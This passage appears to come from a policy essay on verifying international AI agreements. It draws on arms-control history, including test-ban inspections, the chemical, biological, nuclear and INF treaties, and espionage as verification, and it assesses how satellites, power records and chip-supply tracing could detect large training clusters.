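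Khrushchev had grounds for suspicion. An American U-2 spy plane had come down over the Soviet Union in May 1960, wrecking a summit at which a deal had seemed possible. Burr and Montford also found that American officials valued inspections partly as a way to open Soviet society to what President Eisenhower called "qualified observers". In his memoirs Khrushchev admitted that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet position was. The British Admiralty had likewise opposed inspections in the early 1930s because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

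The trade-off does not fully explain the failure. In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed any treaty that did not let the United States carry out some tests, and better inspections would not have changed their minds. American negotiators in the Cold War also sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would have found unsafe, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. The test-ban dispute also only partly fits Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that the watching state never mistakes compliance for cheating. Earthquakes that looked like tests were false alarms of this kind. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, since a state might be punished even when it complied.

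### Can an inspector prove what it has not learned?

Kennedy assured Khrushchev that he would keep inspections separate from other American intelligence gathering, but he had no way to prove it. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls what Kennedy lacked "demonstrable control" over collected information. The two governments must be able to limit what a monitoring tool collects, and the inspected state must be able to confirm that the tool collected nothing beyond that limit.

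A human inspector largely fails this test. The host can choose the route and the length of the visit, but it can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what they saw, even if it confiscates their notes. A fixed camera does better because the two sides can agree on where it points and how much detail it records. Vaynman adds that American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

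To show that a sensor collects only what the agreement allows, its owner may have to reveal how it works, which can expose the owner's secrets. Old and familiar technology therefore has an advantage. Sometimes the information inspectors need is also unavoidably useful to a rival's military. If a treaty requires a country to list its military bases so that inspectors can visit them, its rival also gains a list of targets.

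Vaynman is pessimistic about using AI in inspections because governments keep their best systems secret and even the developers of a neural network cannot fully explain its output. An inspected state would also find it harder to judge which facts were sensitive, because a rival's AI might combine several harmless details into something valuable. This last worry is stronger now that AI is far more capable than when she wrote.

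Inspections could expose AI companies' secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms, and training and user data among the industry's most sensitive information. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of chips to limit the exposure. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires its inspection agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. That legal duty is useful, but as with Kennedy's promise, an inspected state could not confirm that it had been kept.

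Past hacking makes it even harder to show that monitoring equipment stays within agreed limits. A state that suspects its rival of hiding extra code in a camera has little reason to trust the limits they agreed on. American officials know how Russian hackers used a routine software update in the SolarWinds operation, and Chinese officials know that the NSA broke into Huawei. Each government would want to build the monitoring equipment itself and would distrust equipment built by the other.

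### Who decides when verification is good enough?

Daley argues that better monitoring can make AI agreements harder to reach, because the same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from compliance data. Suppose each laboratory reported only its total chip use every month. A year of these reports might still show the timing of a laboratory's experiments and how often its equipment failed. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, they might show when its next model was due. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them again years later with better AI.

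A state that fears inspectors will spy on it will restrict the information it shares. Its rival is then less certain that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. Those demands make the state more afraid of spying and even less willing to share information.

How much access a state demands depends on what it considers adequate verification. Daley takes this part of his argument from Nancy Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (1999), a history of the test-ban talks. Gallagher found that the assumptions about verification that dominated American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreements. Scientists can estimate how small an explosion their instruments will detect, but politicians decide how much risk of undetected explosions to accept.

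The argument over caverns shows how this worked. A cavern could muffle an underground explosion, so opponents of a ban could assume ideal geology and perfect secrecy, and treat the remaining risk as unacceptable. Supporters pointed out how hard such a cavern would be to build and how much a country risked if others discovered it. Both sides were making technical claims, but senators could not decide how to vote from the science alone.

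The official American standard for effective verification has also changed. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* traces it to Paul Nitze, an American negotiator in the 1980s, who considered verification effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side any benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added that it should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. For a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Nitze's standard might require inspectors to catch a run ten times that size before it finished. Baker's addition might require them to notice several runs that each exceeded the threshold by 5 percent, which would take much more detailed records.

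How closely states check each other under a treaty seems to depend only partly on how dangerous the weapons are. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scored treaties by the intensity of their verification. Those covering high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those covering low-risk ones, but there were many exceptions. The ban on biological weapons scored only 18.8, while the Open Skies treaty, which let countries fly over each other to observe their forces, scored 36.5. The analysis found that politics explained such exceptions better than risk did.

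Daley describes how the cycle could develop, but there is no AI agreement yet to test his account against. The missile talks of the 1980s suggest that the cycle can also run in reverse, since American officials lowered their demands once they realised they would have to open their own factories. Inspections of data centres would probably be mutual too, so American laboratories and intelligence agencies would have reason to resist the most intrusive proposals.

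Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the system collected, kept and passed on. This extends Vaynman's idea from single tools to a whole agreement. Privacy-preserving technology may help, but Daley says it is still conjecture that filterability would hold up against a hostile state.

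He also wants experts to test possible ways of cheating before negotiations become decisive, using methods and levels of certainty that both sides have agreed on in advance. This would make it harder for opponents to present each new theory of evasion as proof that an agreement was unverifiable. Scientists did similar joint work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but it took them two decades.

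### What does a record of hacking change?

Hacking affects every part of Coe and Vaynman's model. The table starts from the fast-arming example, where the watching state needed a detection chance of 0.78, and changes one number at a time.

| Term | Possible effect of hacking | Change in the example | Detection chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *l*, chance of success | Stolen methods speed up a secret project | Up by a tenth | 0.91 |
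| *k*, cost of cheating | Stolen methods make the project cheaper | Falls to zero | 0.86 |
| *S*, surplus from the deal | A state that can steal its rival's models loses less if the deal ends | Down by a tenth | 0.92 |
| *G*, gain from success | The rival may steal the forbidden model, so the cheat's lead is short | Down by a tenth | 0.65 |
| *d*, weight on the future | Distrustful leaders expect the deal to be short-lived | Falls to 0.9 | 0.78 |

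The result for *G* is the most surprising, since it means poor security can make a treaty easier to keep. If China could copy any secret American model within weeks, the United States would have less reason to break the agreement by training one. But hacking can also increase *G*, if the forbidden model is good at breaking into networks and its owner would use it that way. The weight on the future has no visible effect here because it reduces the reward for complying and the gain from cheating together. In practice, a deal that nobody expects to last would also have a smaller *S*.

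Hacking can raise or lower the chance of detection, *t*. A government that reads its rival's messages may learn about a secret training run. But a rival that expects this will keep its plans off any network, and a skilled hacker could alter the records inspectors rely on.

The largest effect may be on *W*, which limits how much a state can safely show. A diagram of a data centre's network or the version number of its software means little to an ordinary visitor, but a hacking agency could use either to plan an intrusion. Each inspection therefore gives more away when the inspecting government is good at hacking, so the inspected state can safely show less.

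Spying can make inspections less risky, because inspectors cannot give away what a rival has already stolen. Vaynman similarly points out that a base's location stops being a secret once commercial satellites can photograph it. But a government rarely knows exactly what it has lost. Salt Typhoon, for example, had been inside phone networks for about five years before anyone exposed it. Officials who are unsure whether a secret is still safe will usually go on protecting it.

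Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could carry out the inspections and report only whether each state was complying. Both states would have to trust it to be impartial and to keep their secrets, and UNSCOM failed to keep Iraq's. Hackers also target international inspectors. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in The Hague with equipment for breaking into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects states for compliance with the worldwide ban on those weapons. A joint secretariat for AI would hold records of both countries' chips, and each government would have to assume that the other's hackers were trying to read them.

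## What do past treaties on dual-use technology show?

States have often agreed to limit dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They have mostly succeeded where outsiders could tell the forbidden use from the permitted one, or where inspectors could check compliance closely without learning much else. AI development meets neither condition well, though large training clusters come closer than finished models.

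Vaynman and Volpe (2023) made the widest comparison in *Dual Use Deception*. They listed 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, from firearms to cyber weapons, and looked for attempts to limit each. They scored an earlier and a later period separately for five technologies that had changed greatly, which made 29 episodes to compare.

### Two measures of a technology

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends partly on physical features. Heavy guns and armour distinguish a battleship from a civilian ship, but anthrax looks the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory. It also depends on whether the two uses need different factories, whether armed forces and civilians keep the technology in different places, and how long it takes to convert the technology from one use to the other.

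Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technology tends to be used more widely. Wide use makes inspections riskier, because an inspector who studies one military drone also learns about others that share its parts, and may see unrelated weapons stored nearby. A uranium plant usually stands apart from other military work, so inspecting it reveals less.

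The two measures correspond to terms in Coe and Vaynman's model. Low distinguishability reduces *t*, the chance of detecting a violation. High integration makes inspections add more to *W*, the inspecting state's payoff from attacking.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 episodes, including long-range rockets after 1970. Agreements in both. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and tanks. Agreements in all, with restricted inspections or none. |
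| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements in 3. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 and motor vehicles. One agreement, without inspectors. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell the "dead zone", because states there need close inspections to catch cheating but cannot safely allow them. In the top right cell, states could mostly do without close inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, since intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. Where states did need inspectors, they restricted where the inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, for example, inspectors could count incoming weapons only at named ports of entry.

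The pattern is clear, but the evidence for it is weaker than the table suggests. Vaynman and Volpe scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. In three of the sixteen episodes in the top right cell, victors imposed the limits on defeated countries. The study also counts the absence of a treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although it lists no negotiations for one.

A more serious difficulty is that *Dual Use Deception* gives chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores. In both fields, military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones, and the technology is used narrowly by militaries but widely by civilians. Yet the study puts biotechnology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, and only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Something besides the two measures must explain the difference. Vaynman and Volpe accept that technology is only one influence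 on whether states agree.

### Rockets: easier to limit once they looked different

In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and sites to launch spacecraft, so a photograph could not show which rockets were weapons. The Americans asked to inspect both missile and space facilities, but the Soviets refused and the talks failed.

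By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become less alike. Missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites with a great deal of equipment around them. According to a 1971 American intelligence estimate, the two were easy to tell apart. The United States stopped asking for inspectors, and in 1972 it signed SALT I with the Soviet Union, which froze the number of missile launchers and relied on national technical means, such as satellites, for verification.

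Satellites were also improving in these years, and some scholars credit them. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate emphasised differences between the rockets, not better cameras. Relations had also changed, since the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers and had more to gain from a freeze.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT I's freeze on missile launchers, but the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their warhead totals multiplied. A limit on training compute could similarly push laboratories towards post-training and towards using more compute when running a model.

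The clearest Soviet violation from this period was a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, signed alongside SALT I, allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union began building the Krasnoyarsk radar around 1979, and the United States spotted it by satellite in 1983. The Soviet government first said it was for tracking spacecraft, but admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar before it operated.

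### Anti-satellite weapons: three failed negotiations

Over time, satellites became harder to limit by treaty and rockets became easier. In the 1960s, American analysts were confident they could tell a scientific satellite from one carrying a bomb. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, therefore included no rules for inspecting satellites.

In the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could approach and dock with others, and a craft that could reach a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. U.S. negotiators replied that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Americans in turn feared that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons.

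Further attempts failed in 1981–82 and 1987–89. By then both armed forces relied on satellites for navigation, intelligence and targeting, and companies had begun to sell satellite services. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much about American forces.

Bad relations were only part of the reason the satellite talks failed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, another missile agreement, in June 1979, while those talks were making no progress. The United States also had a military reason to avoid a ban after Reagan announced a plan in 1983 for missile defences that might include weapons in orbit. Governments that want to keep a weapon are quick to conclude that a ban on it can't be verified.

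No treaty banned anti-satellite weapons, so countries had no ban to violate. China, the United States, India and Russia have each destroyed at least one of their own satellites with a missile since 2007. In 2022 the United States promised to stop such tests, and more than thirty countries have made the same promise, but China and Russia have not. A violation would be obvious because the debris stays in orbit, where anyone with a good radar can track it.

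Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI rather than whether they possess it. They acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. The approach also works poorly when the act is secret. The 2015 promise between the United States and China restricted behaviour, and the two still argued over who had stolen what and why.

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

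The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members send each other annual reports on their laboratories and on outbreaks of disease, and they hold a conference every five years.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme inside an apparently civilian organisation. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people. It stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for delivery by long-range missile.

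There were early signs of cheating. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed it. Firmer evidence came only in 1989, sixteen years into the Soviet programme, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain.

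The Biological Weapons Convention had little effect on the two largest powers in its first decades. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme. The convention may have discouraged smaller countries from starting programmes, but that is hard to show, because the difficulty of controlling biological weapons in war could also have deterred them.

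Experts from member states of the Biological Weapons Convention began studying possible inspections in 1991. In 2001 the United States rejected the resulting proposal. The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, objected that a cheating state could still hide work at sites it did not have to declare. Wasil and colleagues add that the United States also worried about American companies' secrets. The proposed inspections were too weak to catch cheating yet too revealing for the United States to accept, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts for the dead zone.

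### Chemical weapons: inspections, destruction and Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better record. It took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Each declares its weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check them. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, members have declared 97 factories that made chemical weapons, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of most of them. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles, which once totalled more than 72,000 tonnes.

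The treaty probably succeeded in large part because of the kind of weapons it banned. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that chemical weapons are unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, so armies lost little by giving them up. The drafters also narrowed the inspectors' task by listing particular chemicals and setting amounts above which a factory must report. The chemical industry won limits on what inspectors could see, to protect its trade secrets.

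The convention's strongest tool is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at a suspicious site in another member's territory, at about twelve hours' notice, and the host may not refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no state has ever asked for one. American law allows the president to turn inspectors away on national security grounds, which contradicts the treaty.

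Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under American and Russian pressure and to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). A sarin attack near Damascus had just killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and international teams removed and destroyed them within about a year. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration but could not establish what was missing.

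In April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. International investigators blamed the Syrian government, but Russia protected it with vetoes in the UN Security Council. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time it had done this to a member.

The hidden weapons were discovered only after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced that the sites had contained dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September.

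The treaty changed Syria's behaviour, since Assad gave up most of his arsenal. But his government hid the rest, and inspectors could not find it for more than a decade, even though they had legal rights to inspect and good reasons for suspicion.

### Nuclear material: inspections that Iraq evaded

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and forbids all other members from acquiring them. The same plants can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that splits easily, and bombs generally need a much higher share than power stations do. The treaty therefore permits enrichment but requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

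Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted nuclear inspections because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector learns little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. But they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, giving the Soviets less reason to attack.

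The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. It tries to detect the loss of that much fresh, weapon-ready material within a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in about that time. It checks less dangerous material less often.

Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked the material a state had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre while Iraqi scientists in other buildings there worked on a secret enrichment programme that had started in the early 1980s. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when they gained far wider access.

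The IAEA responded with stricter rules, called the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. Inspectors can also collect dust from surfaces, which may contain particles of enriched uranium long after a state has removed the equipment. The protocol is voluntary, but about 140 countries have brought it into force.

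Even with such tools, inspectors often need a tip. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear facilities in 2002, and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Iran accepted tight limits and inspections in a 2015 agreement and kept to them until after the United States withdrew in 2018.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason the number stayed low. American alliances and pressure also helped by persuading several governments that they did not need a bomb or could not safely build one. The treaty did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

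### The INF Treaty: full inspections, then collapse

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, a change to military forces that few treaties have matched.

Inspectors at Soviet bases had to check that containers for a permitted missile, the SS-25, did not hold the banned SS-20. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes their solution, a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the readings differed and inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening the container.

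Such missiles had many military uses, and officials on both sides feared that inspectors would spy on other weapons and factories. They therefore agreed to limit inspections to thirteen years. Inspectors left in 2001, and each country then relied on its own intelligence.

American intelligence officials say Russia began secretly developing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in the mid-2000s. The treaty let a country test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. The officials say Russia first flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but according to the officials, the two together allowed Russia to develop the banned missile.

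The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, about five years after the first tests, and accused Russia publicly in 2014. Russia deployed the missile anyway. It said the range was only 480 kilometres and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile defence launchers in Romania. The United States withdrew in August 2019. NATO governments accepted the American evidence, but most of it remains secret, so outsiders cannot check it fully. The United States had another reason to leave, because China had never joined the treaty and had built many such missiles.

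Inspectors might not have caught the violation even if they had stayed, since their visits covered declared sites connected with the old missiles. The larger problem was that Russia did not comply even after the violation was detected and the United States complained, because it valued the weapon more than the treaty.

### How long did cheating go undetected?

| Violation | What exposed it | Approximate time to exposure | Was the weapon ready? |
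|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | Satellites | 4 years | No |
| Iraq's enrichment programme | Inspections after its defeat in war | 9 years | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | 16 years | Yes |
| Syria's hidden sarin | An attack on civilians | 3½ years | Yes |
| Russia's cruise missile | American intelligence | 5 years after the first tests | Not yet deployed |

All these delays are far longer than the roughly 90 days it took to train Grok 4. Inspectors working under ordinary peacetime rules were not the first to expose any of the five violations. But the table cannot include cheating that inspections deterred. Inspections can also force a cheating state to build separate secret sites, which cost more and give spies something to find.

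The Krasnoyarsk radar is the most encouraging case for AI, because it took years to build and a satellite could see it long before it was useful. Satellites could also see a very large data centre long before it was ready to use. The Soviet biological weapons laboratories are the worrying comparison, because their buildings looked legitimate and the violation happened inside.

### Where does AI fall?

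Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and describe the obstacles to controlling it as "insurmountable". They were thinking mainly of military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in their code. A limit on training compute, however, could apply to every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still have to distinguish a forbidden run from permitted work on the same chips, but they would not have to distinguish military AI from civilian AI.

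Finished models fit the dead zone well because the same weights can be used for office work and hacking. A little more training can change what a model is good at, and inspecting the file from the outside reveals almost nothing. Companies, armies and spy agencies can all use the same model, so letting a rival study it would give away a great deal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* finds no AI equivalent of the neutron detector. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet say conclusively what a model might do.

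**Large training clusters** lie between nuclear material and the dead zone. The buildings are easy to find, much like uranium plants, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes intelligence agencies already know where most large clusters are. The activity inside is much harder to judge, because an operator can use new software instructions to switch a cluster from answering customers' questions to training a model. Clusters are also far more integrated than nuclear plants, since one site may serve banks, hospitals and an intelligence agency.

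The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, about seven times the number of AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, so the number of data centres should not be an obstacle to monitoring them.

The IAEA's methods also suggest how often inspectors would have to check a cluster. If the threshold were 10²⁶ operations, 100,000 H100 chips running at a third of their rated speed would reach it in about 18 days. Inspectors would need to look at the records more often than that to catch an undeclared run before it reached the threshold. A site with 1.5 million chips could reach it in little more than a day, so only continuous monitoring would work there.

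Accounting errors could also hide violations. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel can produce eight tonnes a year. If instruments measure the total to within 1 percent, 80 kilograms could disappear within the margin of error, which is enough for ten bombs. To notice one missing bomb's worth, inspectors would have to measure the plant's output to within 0.1 percent. Compute accounting could be less precise. The cluster of 100,000 chips can perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and inspectors would need to account for them to within about 5 percent to notice one forbidden run. At the larger site, they would need to be within about 0.3 percent. But inspectors can weigh plutonium, while they would have to trust a cluster's records or find some way to test them.

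Some researchers are more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review of this literature, cites Baker, who argued in 2023 that checking compliance with AI agreements could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear arms control if governments focused on chips and prepared verification methods in advance. It also cites Hickey, who drew on the INF Treaty to argue that developers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

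Baker's proposal is more promising than Hickey's for the near future, because chips are physical and a label on a model is easy to remove. Governments could also make training clusters less integrated with other uses by requiring large runs to happen at dedicated sites, away from intelligence work and most commercial customers. That would make the clusters more like nuclear technology, but companies could no longer shift the same chips freely between training and other work.

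### Why the comparison may mislead

Even 29 episodes is a small sample, and many involve the same two governments during the same rivalry. The Cuban missile crisis, changes of leader and the Soviet Union's collapse each affected several treaties at once, so it is hard to isolate how much the technology mattered. A technology's scores can also change. Vaynman and Volpe moved drones into the dead zone from 2006 onward, after cheap commercial models spread, and an assessment of AI made in 2026 may also become outdated.

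Private companies lead AI development, while governments ran most of the programmes that nuclear treaties covered, so the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. After the United States joined it, Congress passed a law in 1998 that bound private firms, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for them. But most chemical companies had no interest in making weapons, whereas a leading AI company would have to restrict its main product.

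Arms control is also slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nuclear inspections took decades to develop and still have gaps. It cites Belfield, who thinks similar institutions for AI could take "years or decades". Governments may also be less prepared than they once were. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) describes the loss of trained staff, routines and professional relationships that governments need before they can negotiate.

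The last difficulty is that many scholars think rivals accept limits only when they are roughly equal, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in missiles by the 1970s. The decline of nuclear arms control gives this view some support. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia blocked inspections in 2022 and openly suspended its participation the next year because of Western support for Ukraine, so nobody had to discover the breach. Both countries said they would still respect the limits.

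New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limits in place, but the United States declined, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, a period that ended in August. The declaration by China, Russia and the United States from Shenzhen set out no steps towards new limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

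China has little reason to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said in November that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he will cut 2,000 of his own, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

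Negotiators can at least count warheads, but the United States and China would first have to agree on what equality in AI means. They could compare chips, the best available models or how fast each country is improving. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would be the same for both countries, but it would favour whichever one gets more from each operation.

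## Can espionage and surveillance do the work of inspectors?

Espionage has sometimes done the work of inspectors well. Several important arms agreements of the twentieth century had no inspectors, and the parties watched each other with spies, intercepted signals and satellites. This is the best reply to the objection that hacking and spying rule out an AI treaty, because if the spying is good enough, neither side has to admit inspectors. The reply is strongest for large data centres under construction and much weaker for the training inside them.

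### Warships that nobody could hide

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and the London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. Battleships took years to build, usually in open yards. The British Admiralty told the cabinet in 1932 that inspections to check the number of ships or the size of their guns were "clearly unnecessary", according to documents that Coe and Vaynman quote. French officials agreed that a navy could hardly prepare a dockyard and lay a keel without the world knowing.

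Espionage also helped settle the terms. During the Washington conference, American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Japan was publicly demanding seven tons of battleships for every ten American tons, but the telegrams showed that it would accept six. The American negotiators held out until Japan agreed to six.

Spies were worse at judging a ship's size. The Admiralty expected to miss small excesses in tonnage but notice large ones, which was too optimistic. Italy built heavy cruisers well over the 10,000-ton limit, and Britain got good evidence of this only in 1936, when one put into Gibraltar for repairs. Germany accepted a limit of 35,000 tons per battleship but built the *Bismarck* at almost 42,000, and British intelligence believed the ship was 35,000 tons.

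The limits on the number of ships held better. Japan left the naval treaty system openly, with two years' notice, and then built the largest battleships in history. Data centres pose a similar problem because outsiders can count the buildings but may badly misjudge what is inside.

### SALT I and the right to watch

SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, both signed in 1972, went further by protecting surveillance. In each treaty, the parties promised to use national technical means consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law", not to interfere with the other side's means when used that way, and not to obstruct them through deliberate concealment. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its existing construction practices.

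Neither agreement defines "national technical means." Both governments had satellites in mind, but the United States did not officially admit to photographing the Soviet Union from space until 1978. The vague term let each side tolerate the other's spying without describing its own.

A joint commission handled complaints in private. In 1973 Soviet officials objected that American crews were covering missile silos with shelters while working on them. The United States replied that the shelters kept out the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by about half.

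Besides satellites, the United States used listening posts to pick up the measurements that missiles broadcast to their engineers during test flights. After the Iranian revolution of 1979 closed two of these posts, the United States and China set up replacements in Xinjiang, in western China. The two countries that matter most for an AI treaty have therefore already spied together on a third country's weapons.

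### What could each source reveal about AI?

Satellite images show the outside of a data centre in some detail. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what to look for: a huge flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of identical backup generators and clusters of cooling fans. A similar hall with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. At sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, the images contradicted some of what companies had announced.

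Satellite images cannot show how many chips a hall contains or what kind. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from others. The FAS study concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that smaller sites are harder to find, mainly because their cooling equipment looks more ordinary.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite might see |
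|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The paper cites a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose software searched satellite images for data centres. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the test assumed that nobody was trying to hide the sites.

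Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Because they run day and night, infrared images may show a building that stays at nearly the same temperature. An operator could try to hide the heat by pumping it into a river or building underground, though instruments can sometimes detect the digging.

**Power records** show a data centre's large, steady load, but a foreign government would usually have to steal them. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily. Some American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 megawatts, so a mine would make good cover for a secret cluster. A site with its own gas turbines might not appear in the grid's records, although a satellite could see the turbines.

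**Chip supply records** are more comprehensive. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips untraced, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

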